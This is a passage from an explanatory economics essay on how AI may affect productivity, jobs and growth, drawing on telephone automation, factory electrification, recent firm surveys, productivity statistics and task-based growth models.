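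Women who were already operators did worse. To follow them through marriages and name changes, the economists used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They traced 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, and compared them with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators in cities that had automated were less likely to have the same job and less likely to be working at all. Those still working were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some had moved to other jobs in the telephone industry, and older women were especially likely to have stopped working.

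This is some of the best evidence on what happens when a machine takes over a common job, but it is only partly reassuring about AI. Telephone operators were a small share of the workforce, and the next generation found typing and secretarial jobs, cognitive labour that no machine could yet do. AI could affect both the old job and its replacements at the same time. Even in the 1920s and 1930s, the recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when employers had less reason to create jobs for young women.

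Although individual cities changed suddenly, automating the whole telephone network took decades. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the network, started using it only in the late 1910s and finished converting in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2022), in *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation*, attribute much of the delay to how closely the operators' work was tied to the rest of the business. A single changeover took two or three years to prepare and required new telephones, numbers and directories.

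Meanwhile, the network kept growing. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 153,000 in 1940, even though 60 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials by then. The remaining work, such as long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, was harder to reduce to a rule and went to more experienced staff. Young, white, American-born women made up 69 percent of these operators in 1920 but 28 percent in 1940.

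### Does work still have to be routine first?

In all these cases, people turned the work into a routine before a machine took it over. De Prony's mathematicians reduced the calculation of logarithms to addition long before a machine could add the columns. AT&T first had to give every subscriber a number that a switch could follow. Work that nobody could describe as a series of exact steps stayed with people.

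That condition is much weaker for AI. A language model learns patterns from examples, so nobody has to write out rules for understanding an angry letter about a burst pipe. Older software in the insurance office would have needed a clerk to turn the letter into a form. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) cites an early test in which an AI system and twenty experienced lawyers looked for problems in confidentiality agreements. The system was 94 percent accurate and took 26 seconds, while the lawyers averaged 85 percent and took 92 minutes. These agreements are among the most standardised contracts, so the test shows less about unstructured work than it seems to. But today's models can do much more than that test required, and nobody has to break a day-long programming job into steps for them.

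Every entry in de Prony's tables had one right answer, and someone could test a run of 200 by looking at the last one. A legal strategy or a decision on a disputed claim has no such test, so someone may have to go through the reasoning again, which uses up part of the time saved. Asking a second AI system to check is only a partial solution, because two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake. Edward Sang, a nineteenth-century maker of tables, had a similar worry about de Prony's human computers. He suspected that they had copied from one another, which would have made their agreement worthless as a check, though Sang had never seen the tables and Roegel thinks he exaggerated. Work with answers that are easy to check, such as software with good tests, is therefore likely to change sooner than work whose quality is a matter of judgment.

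AI may also reverse some of the division that Babbage recommended. Splitting a job saves money when only part of it needs a highly paid worker. If one system can do every part cheaply, passing the work between people only adds delay and misunderstandings. Babbage's argument still applies to choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one, and to how the people who supervise the models use their time.

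### Is language a better parallel than steam?

Fang and colleagues argue that AI has more in common with language, writing and printing than with the steam engine. An engine adds to muscle power, while writing lets people store what they know outside their heads and build on what others have stored. Printing made those records cheap to copy. AI, in their account, can also analyse the records and produce new ones. On this view, AI can affect so many occupations at once because nearly all of them use language.

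They put the argument into an equation:

P = A × C^α × K^β × E^γ

P is cognitive productivity, C is human mental capacity, K is the knowledge people can access, E is effort, and A covers everything else. The exponents add up to one. Writing and printing increased K, and AI multiplies C and E. If each exponent is one third, doubling knowledge raises productivity by 26 percent, while multiplying both capacity and effort by ten multiplies productivity by about 4.6. These numbers only illustrate the equation, because Fang and colleagues do not estimate the exponents from data.

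The equation also assumes that AI can only help people and not replace them, which is the question that matters most to workers. It multiplies by human capacity, so output is zero without people. In another of their equations, total output is a sum over tasks, and AI does some of the tasks alone. AI could then replace people in one task after another, as happened to the human computers. On this point AI is closer to the calculating engine than to writing, which never took over a whole job because a book cannot answer a letter or settle a claim.

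The history of printing does not support expectations of fast growth either. Gutenberg developed his press around 1440, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity began to grow about 160 years later. Most Europeans could not read until the nineteenth century, which limited the use of books. AI has less of this problem because people can give it instructions in the language they already speak. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch.

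## How long does it take to reorganise work around a new technology, and how far has AI got?

Trying a new tool takes much less time than rebuilding a workplace around it. American factories took about four decades to rebuild around the electric motor, from its first use to drive factory machinery in 1883 to the jump in manufacturing productivity after 1919. Economists have often used this history to explain how a powerful technology can barely change productivity statistics for a generation.

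### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how it turned steel or iron shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected these line shafts to the machines, which therefore had to stand in rows beneath them, even if the work then had to zigzag across the building. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room. Workers spent part of their time tightening belts and filling thousands of small oilers.

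The first factory owners to buy large motors changed almost none of this. They put the motor where the steam engine had been and belted it to the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Electricity let a mill get its power from a distant river, and printers and clothing makers liked the motors' cleanliness and steady speed. But steam was still cheaper in most large plants. In 1899 motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery, and only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light.

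During the 1890s some engineers cut the long shafts into short ones, each with its own motor and group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 departments. With this arrangement, called group drive, a manager could shut down one department while the others kept working, and could put machines for related jobs in the same room. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power was only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so this saved less than 1 percent of total costs.

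The larger gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could carry heavy parts into place through the space where the belts had been. The rooms were brighter and cleaner, and operators could change a machine's speed without leaving their work to move a belt. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports that factory output had risen by 20 or 30 percent, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied many of these reports, but even a third of that gain would have been worth far more than the savings on coal.

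The buildings changed as well. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, point out that walls no longer had to support heavy shafting, so companies could build lighter, single-storey factories. Materials then moved through the plant in a line, with less carrying back and forth, and a company could rearrange one section without stopping the rest.

### Why it took forty years

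By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to replace other methods for nearly all large machine tools, but it became the usual method only in the 1920s. David and Wright put much of the delay down to old factories that still worked. Suppose an old mill spends $95 in running costs on each batch of cloth. A new electric mill would spend $80, plus $20 towards the cost of its building and machines, for a total of $100. The owner of the old mill is better off keeping it, because its building and machines are already paid for. Someone starting from nothing would choose the electric mill, since a new mill of the old type would cost $115 a batch. Electrification therefore depended on old plants wearing out and new ones being built. One shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

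Other things had to change too. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers had to redesign machines they had built for belts. Power had to become cheap and easy to buy. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought it from utilities for 57 percent. Buyers needed to know what to do with the motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free.

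American manufacturing (Devine):

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1919 and 1929, manufacturing output rose by 64 percent while hours worked fell by 5 percent. Total factor productivity (TFP) in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year, up from less than 1 percent a year over the previous three decades or so.

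Electrification was only one cause of the surge in factory productivity in the 1920s. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers had a strong reason to save labour, and the investment boom of the 1920s gave them the opportunity. Still, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing, which suggests a common cause, and the productivity of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most. The surge was much weaker outside the factories. In the private economy as a whole, TFP rose by about 22 percent over the decade, or 2 percent a year.

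### Computers and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David responded in *Computer and Dynamo* by comparing computers with the dynamo, the generator that made electric power practical. He argued that both needed a long period of adjustment before they could raise productivity.

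Productivity growth soon gave this argument some support. Output per hour in American business grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). Part of the gain came from rapid improvements in computers and chips, and part from businesses such as shops and wholesalers that reorganised around them. But growth fell back to 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2022, so the surge only partly resolved Solow's paradox. The surge came about 45 years after the first commercial computers but only 15 years after IBM's personal computer, so the length of the delay also depends on the starting point chosen.

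Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later named this pattern the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology first spend time and money on new procedures, skills and software. The statistics include the hours spent on this work but omit much of what it produces, so measured productivity falls or stagnates at first and overshoots later.

The hypothetical insurance office, for example, has 100 workers who settle 100,000 claims a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the process and train their colleagues instead of settling claims. In the third year, all 100 work on claims again, and each settles a quarter more than before.

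| Year | Workers on claims | Claims settled | Claims per worker, as measured | Claims per worker, counting the redesign as output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 90,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 90,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 125,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |

In the last column, the redesign is valued at the number of claims the ten workers would otherwise have settled. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in the first year and rises by 39 percent in the third, although the true change is a single increase of 25 percent.

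The example also shows why relying on the J-curve argument is risky. The figures for the first two years would be exactly the same if the new process turned out to be no better than the old one. Productivity is likely to be weak early in a reorganisation whether it eventually succeeds or fails.

### Most firms use AI, but not much

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Overall, 69 percent of firms used some form of AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. In Britain the share had risen from 61 to 71 percent in less than a year. These figures include older kinds of machine learning and robots. The most common use was writing text with language models, at 41 percent of firms. Adoption rates depend heavily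 on the question and the sample. In a US Census Bureau survey, the American figure was only 18 percent in December 2025.

The executives used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28 percent never used it at work. American employees, whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed separately, averaged about 1.8 hours. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

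The survey became known for finding that 89 percent of the executives reported no effect from AI on their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29 percent. This figure is rough because the executives chose between broad categories, and the economists counted a small effect as 2.5 percent and a large one as 7.5 percent. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years, with a higher average of about 2.3 percent in the United States.

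With so little use, AI could hardly have had a large effect. Suppose an employee uses AI for 1.8 hours in a 40-hour week and gets 14 percent more done in that time, the average gain in a well-known study of customer-support workers. The employee's weekly output rises by only 0.6 percent. If AI doubled what the employee did in those hours, weekly output would still rise by only 4.5 percent. An executive might easily miss a change of 1 percent in sales per employee, because that figure varies for many other reasons. The calculation works less well for agents that work alone for hours once given a task, but few firms were using AI that way when the survey took place.

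The surveys also show little of the heavy spending on reorganisation that the J-curve assumes. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 executives, most of whose companies were using AI mainly through subscriptions. Baslandze and colleagues think the missing productivity gains probably reflect a delay before new products bring in revenue. But they also find that the typical firm has added little capital, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology. Most companies seem to be fitting AI into their existing work, like the mill owner who put a motor where the steam engine had been, rather than going through a long redesign.

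### What the national figures can show

Frey (2026) is more pessimistic in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but businesses can temporarily raise that figure by working people and machines harder. Frey's preferred measure, which removes this effect, rose by only 0.2 percent in a year.

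Frey calls the adjusted figure labour productivity, but the series he links to, the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), adjusts TFP. Giving workers more equipment raises labour productivity, or output per hour, but doesn't by itself raise TFP, so the two measures can easily diverge during a boom in building data centres for AI.

Newer figures show that adjusted TFP fell by 0.4 percent over the year to mid-2026, but this is only weak support for Frey's case. Within that year, its annual rate went from plus 2.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to minus 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. American technology can't have got worse that quickly, so much of the movement must be noise. A one-year change of 0.2 percent is weak evidence either way for the same reason.

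Output per hour has done better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years. The bureau first estimated 3.6 percent, so figures for single quarters need some caution here too. Over the full year, output per hour grew 2.4 percent. Growth has averaged 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle, but that is only about its average since 1947.

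AI probably didn't start the improvement. Carollo and colleagues think it mostly reflects changes that came before the spread of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). Part of the improvement may also be a measurement error. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) warns that official benchmarks may leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working, which would undercount hours and make output per hour look too high.

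Workers have received little of the recent gain. Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7 percent in the year that output per hour rose by 2.4 percent, and labour's share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. The same pattern appeared in Engels' pause, though labour's share began falling long before chatbots came into use.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth and estimates which kind the economy is in now. With data up to the end of 2025, the chance of a high-growth period was 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on TFP. The model produced a similar split when the researchers gave it only the data up to 1997, when the 1990s boom was already under way. Output per hour again gave the higher chance. Weak TFP therefore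 doesn't prove that nothing is happening, but a single precedent can't show that a boom will follow.

The clearest sign of something new is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), output per worker there grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent in the whole economy. Output per worker in the sector always grows quickly, but it has averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010. The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers but produces roughly 7 percent of output, because each worker produces about four times the average. Six extra percentage points of growth there would add as much as 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy.

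That would be a large contribution from such a small sector, but it may come partly from selling AI rather than using it. Data centres have a lot of equipment and very few staff, so building more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if nobody in publishing or broadcasting works differently.

### The cost of checking

Frey also gives a reason to expect small gains even after firms have had time to adjust. People have to spend part of the time that AI saves on checking its output, which Frey calls the "verification tax". Earlier software needed little of this checking, because programs such as spreadsheets do arithmetic reliably.

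AI raised productivity by 14 percent in customer support, where questions are fairly standard and answers are easy to judge. By contrast, a randomised trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, found that experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They spent much of their time writing instructions, waiting and correcting the results. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which opposing lawyers had found.

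The programming trial used tools from early 2025, and METR has since found that new models can complete much longer software tasks, so the 19 percent figure is probably a poor guide to programming today. The legal example gives more reason to doubt that gains will come quickly, because a filing is only useful if the court can rely on it. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a firm can stop checking their work only once it has good reason to trust them.

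### Where AI has changed work much more

AI companies have gone much further than the typical firm in reorganising work around AI. In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, Anthropic said its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing the work.

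Writing 45 times as much code doesn't mean each engineer produces 45 times as much value. Code matters for what it does, and a short program that does the job is better than a long one. When code takes less effort to produce, people also write tests, experiments and small tools that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Some of these are valuable, but probably less so per line than the code engineers already thought worth writing. Someone also has to decide what to build, check that it works and maintain it. This work can limit what engineers produce, just as weaving limited the output of cloth after mills began spinning yarn cheaply.

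National statistics would miss some of the gain even if it were large. When a company writes software for its own use, statisticians value it mainly by what it costs to produce. So if the same engineers write far more software for the same pay, its recorded value hardly changes. The gain shows up in output only later, when the software helps the company sell more or spend less.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of useful work because it uses whole projects. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and an agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable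 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each scored about 21 percent.

This is a very large change for thirteen months, but the index measures what agents can do, not how much work people give them. The best agent still falls short on nearly six projects in ten. A client who can judge the work at a glance can let the agent try every project and pay a freelancer to do the ones where it falls short, but a client who needs a day to check each project may save nothing.

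### Are young people losing jobs?

If AI were already replacing many workers, employment figures might show it before productivity figures did. The evidence is mixed and mostly concerns early-career workers.

In a 2025 study, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from the payroll company ADP to compare employment in occupations where AI can do more or less of the work. They allowed for events that affected a whole firm, such as a fall in its sales. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 percent relative to others. They put the gap at 19 percent in an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

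A gap of 19 percent would arise if employment fell by 10 percent in the exposed occupations and grew by 11 percent in the others, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of the jobs have gone. The comparison is persuasive to the extent that nothing except AI affected the two groups differently. It is difficult to be sure of this, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

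*Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but found no discernible fall in total employment. Both can be true because an employer can hire fewer beginners for years before its workforce shrinks noticeably. English bootmaking declined in much the same way. British executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also expected about two-thirds of their AI-related job cuts to come from hiring fewer people.

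Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had fallen even in jobs with little exposure to AI, a pattern that a weak economy would produce but AI alone would not.

AI's effects can differ greatly between kinds of work. Yotzov and colleagues cite research finding that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20 to 50 percent and raised demand for freelance machine-learning programming by 24 percent. They also cite a Danish study that found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or employment up to 2024. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that AI has made it harder for some young people to get a first job, but they don't show a general loss of work.

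### A delay or a small effect?

AI's small effect on productivity so far could reflect the usual delay or be a sign that the effect will stay small. The national figures fit both explanations about equally well, because a powerful tool that most people use for less than two hours a week has much the same effect as a weak one.

The timing of the evidence suggests a delay. When Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the past three years, the best agents could complete only a few percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The executives were describing tools that helped with parts of jobs, so their answers can't show what happens when a system can do a large share of the projects alone. Most of their firms also hadn't reorganised anything, and reorganisation produced most of the gain from electricity in factories.

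Still, a delay doesn't guarantee a large effect later. Many technologies spread slowly and never matter much. Computers did bring a surge in productivity growth, but it lasted less than a decade. The executives, who know their businesses and have a good record of forecasting their sales, expect AI to add less than half a percent a year to productivity over the next three years. They may be underestimating how quickly the models will improve, but they may also know about obstacles that outsiders don't see.

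A better test would compare firms that have reorganised their work around AI with similar firms that only pay for subscriptions, much as David and Wright compared industries that had electrified to different degrees. If the reorganised firms pull ahead over several years, the delay is the better explanation. Economists would have to account for the fact that more productive firms are already more likely to use AI, or they would credit AI with advantages those firms had anyway.

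### Could AI do the reorganising itself?

Detroit Edison had to send engineers along with electric motors to redesign factories around them, and the supply of engineers was limited. An AI agent can do some of this redesign work itself. In the insurance office, it could read the procedure manuals, find where claims are delayed, write the software that connects the old database to the new system, test it on last year's claims and answer the clerks' questions while they learn. If the ten workers in the J-curve example finished the change in six months instead of two years, the office would lose 5,000 claims' worth of output during the change instead of 20,000, and would reach the higher level of output 18 months earlier.

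Other causes of the forty-year delay are also weaker for AI. Firms already have computers and internet connections, so they don't have to wait for the equivalent of a power network, although the supply of computing capacity limits how much AI they can use. Office procedures also need replacing sooner than brick mills, or at least cost less to abandon. In the example of the two cloth mills, the owner kept the old one because a replacement cost $20 a batch. If AI cut that to $10, the new mill would cost $90 a batch in total, against $95 to run the old one, and the owner would switch at once.

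But a reorganisation needs much that is not in any manual. The clerks know which garages inflate their repair bills and which customers will complain, and they may not want to explain this to a system that could take their jobs. A manager has to decide who is responsible for a wrong payment. Someone has to persuade the supervisor to stop signing every letter. When AT&T changed cities over to dialling, an AI agent could have drawn up each new directory in an afternoon, but people would still have had to install the telephones.

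Rapid progress in AI can also be a reason to wait. A firm that spent 2025 designing a process in which people checked every paragraph from a chatbot might have had to redesign it in 2026 for agents that complete whole projects. Some managers will put off reorganising until the models change more slowly. Others will reorganise repeatedly, taking some workers away from their usual work each time.

Anthropic is the best example so far of a company where AI has helped change how people work, but it is an unusually easy case. Its engineers understand the models, can often test code automatically and don't need to persuade sceptical senior managers. An ordinary insurer has none of these advantages. It may change more slowly than a new competitor that uses agents from the start and hires people only to handle disputed claims, just as it was easier to build a new factory around unit drive than to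 convert an old one. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms are more likely to use AI. If new firms take customers from old ones, an industry can reorganise faster than most of the companies in it, though the people who lose their jobs at the old firms may not be the ones the new firms hire.

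## How much could automating cognitive work raise economic growth?

Economists who estimate how much AI could add to growth mostly use the same kind of model, which treats the economy as a list of tasks. Their estimates still range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 15 percent a year, mainly because they put different numbers into the model.

### An economy made of tasks

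Joseph Zeira published a simple version of the model in 1998, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, later applied it to AI. In the model, producing anything takes many tasks. People or capital can do each one, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Capital means machines, buildings, computers and software, including AI systems. A task is automated when capital replaces people in doing it. To settle a claim for storm damage, for example, an insurer has to read the customer's letter, check the policy and inspect the roof. AI could take over the first two tasks, but a person would still have to inspect the roof.

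How much automation helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is below one, the tasks complement each other, and any task that has not been sped up is a weak link that limits the whole process. For example, an insurer that can read a million letters an hour still can't settle a claim for roof damage until someone has inspected the roof.

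Weak links also take a growing share of spending. William Baumol observed in 1967 that farming and manufacturing had become much more productive and had shrunk as a share of the economy, while services that were harder to improve had grown. Aghion and his co-authors conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

### The weak-link arithmetic

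Suppose AI makes 30 percent of all tasks free, measured by their share of today's costs, and the elasticity is 0.5. At that elasticity, output follows a simple rule:

1/Y = 0.3/x + 0.7/z

Y is the economy's output, x is the amount of the automated tasks that gets done and z is the amount of all the other tasks. Each is measured relative to today, so all three start at 1. The gain comes in two steps:

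- AI can do the automated tasks in unlimited amounts, so 0.3/x falls to zero. If nothing else changes, Y rises to 1/0.7, or about 1.43.
- The workers and machines that used to do those tasks move to the others, which raises z to 1/0.7. Y then rises to 1/0.7², or about 2.04.

If the automated tasks cost nothing, output would roughly double, and better AI couldn't raise it any further. Even getting close to this ceiling would take a lot of progress. If AI cut the cost of the automated tasks by 90 percent, output would rise by 58 percent, and a cut of 99 percent would raise it by 88 percent.

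For any share of costs s and any elasticity σ below one, the ceiling is

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

Highest possible output, as a multiple of today's:

| Share of costs that AI makes free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 30% | 1.66 | 2.04 | 4.16 |
| 60% | 3.70 | 6.25 | 39 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 10,000 |

The last weak links to be automated matter most. At an elasticity of 0.5, raising the automated share of costs from 30 to 60 percent triples the ceiling, but raising it from 60 to 90 percent multiplies the ceiling by sixteen. This is why Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only after AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. For example, computers can already invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects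 of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that Jones holds this view while accepting that AI will keep improving rapidly.

The same formula gives a rough ceiling for cognitive work as a whole. Cognitive occupations employ about 62 percent of American workers (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*), and labour receives about 60 percent of income, so cognitive labour makes up roughly 37 percent of costs. Making all of it free would multiply output by about 2.6 at an elasticity of 0.5. British output per worker rose nearly 2.8 times between 1780 and 1900, so on these assumptions fully automating cognitive work would raise output per worker about as much as industrialisation did over those 120 years.

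This ceiling assumes a fixed number of workers and a fixed stock of capital, so investment could raise it. It also assumes that accountants who become roof inspectors would be as productive as the existing inspectors. The ceiling is on the level of output, so the effect on growth also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. Doubling output would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth if it took ten years, and less than 2 if it took forty.

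### How firm is the limit?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case for strong weak links, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Economists can't easily observe that elasticity, but many have estimated the one between labour and capital, and they almost always find a value below one. Those estimates include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

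A second clue is that computers' share of business income rose to about 4.3 percent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If extra computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would probably be spending a larger share on it.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that making a third of the economy infinitely productive would raise output by less than 20 percent. That figure includes only the first of the two steps above. If the freed workers and machines moved to other tasks, the gain would be nearly 80 percent at the same elasticity. The lower figure may be about right for the first few years, before displaced people find other work, but it is too low for the long run.

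The elasticity might also change. Past estimates mostly reflect how firms adjusted to ordinary price changes. When one part of a process becomes almost free, a firm has a strong reason to redesign the rest. The insurance office could ask customers to photograph their own roofs, which would avoid many inspections without using a robot. Firms have redesigned processes like this before, but estimates based on a fixed list of tasks leave such changes out.

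Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which automation helps produce new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result is useful only for the decades of slower acceleration before that point.

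A weak point in the historical half of their work is that it relies on ChatGPT's research into which tasks American firms had automated in each year. On that basis, at least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if firms had stopped automating new tasks. But if the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated minimum advantage over people in annual productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

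Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take weak links. People also disagree about timing. Bayesian Investor thinks automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and so expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026).

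### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues quantify three scenarios for the next few years in the United States. They published the work in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company that sells AI, so they have a possible conflict of interest. They don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They publish their equations and let readers change the inputs, which makes the work easier to check than an ordinary company forecast.

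What each scenario assumes for 2030:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people or firms use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |
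| Ease of moving to a different kind of occupation, compared with normal | 100% | 47% | 24% |
| Share of missing jobs that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of human work done with AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent depending on the scenario. The same calculation gives 1.4 percent for mid-2026. AI's share would therefore have to triple in three and a half years to reach the modest scenario, and grow more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one.

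To get from there to productivity, the economists multiply labour's share of income by the share of work done with AI and by the gain on that work. For the substantial scenario, this gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

The last factor, 0.45, is the 57 percent gain written as a logarithm. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by about 3 percent, or 3.1 percent in the full simulation.

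Results at the start of 2030, with percentage differences measured against the same economy without AI unless the row says otherwise (Korinek and colleagues):

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
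| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

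GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms need additional capital to do the tasks that people used to do. Wages outside cognitive work rise because output is now limited by the work of electricians, nursing assistants and builders. An economy that can design ten times as many buildings needs more people to put them up. In the model, office workers take time to move into these jobs, so their wages fall or they become unemployed.

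In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned without AI, although GDP is a third larger. Owners of capital receive the whole gain, which would be a more severe version of Engels' pause. A yearly transfer of about 9 percent of GDP could restore the lost income of cognitive workers and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. The United States spends roughly that share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare combined, but no government has transferred that much in response to a new technology.

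### Where the capital comes from

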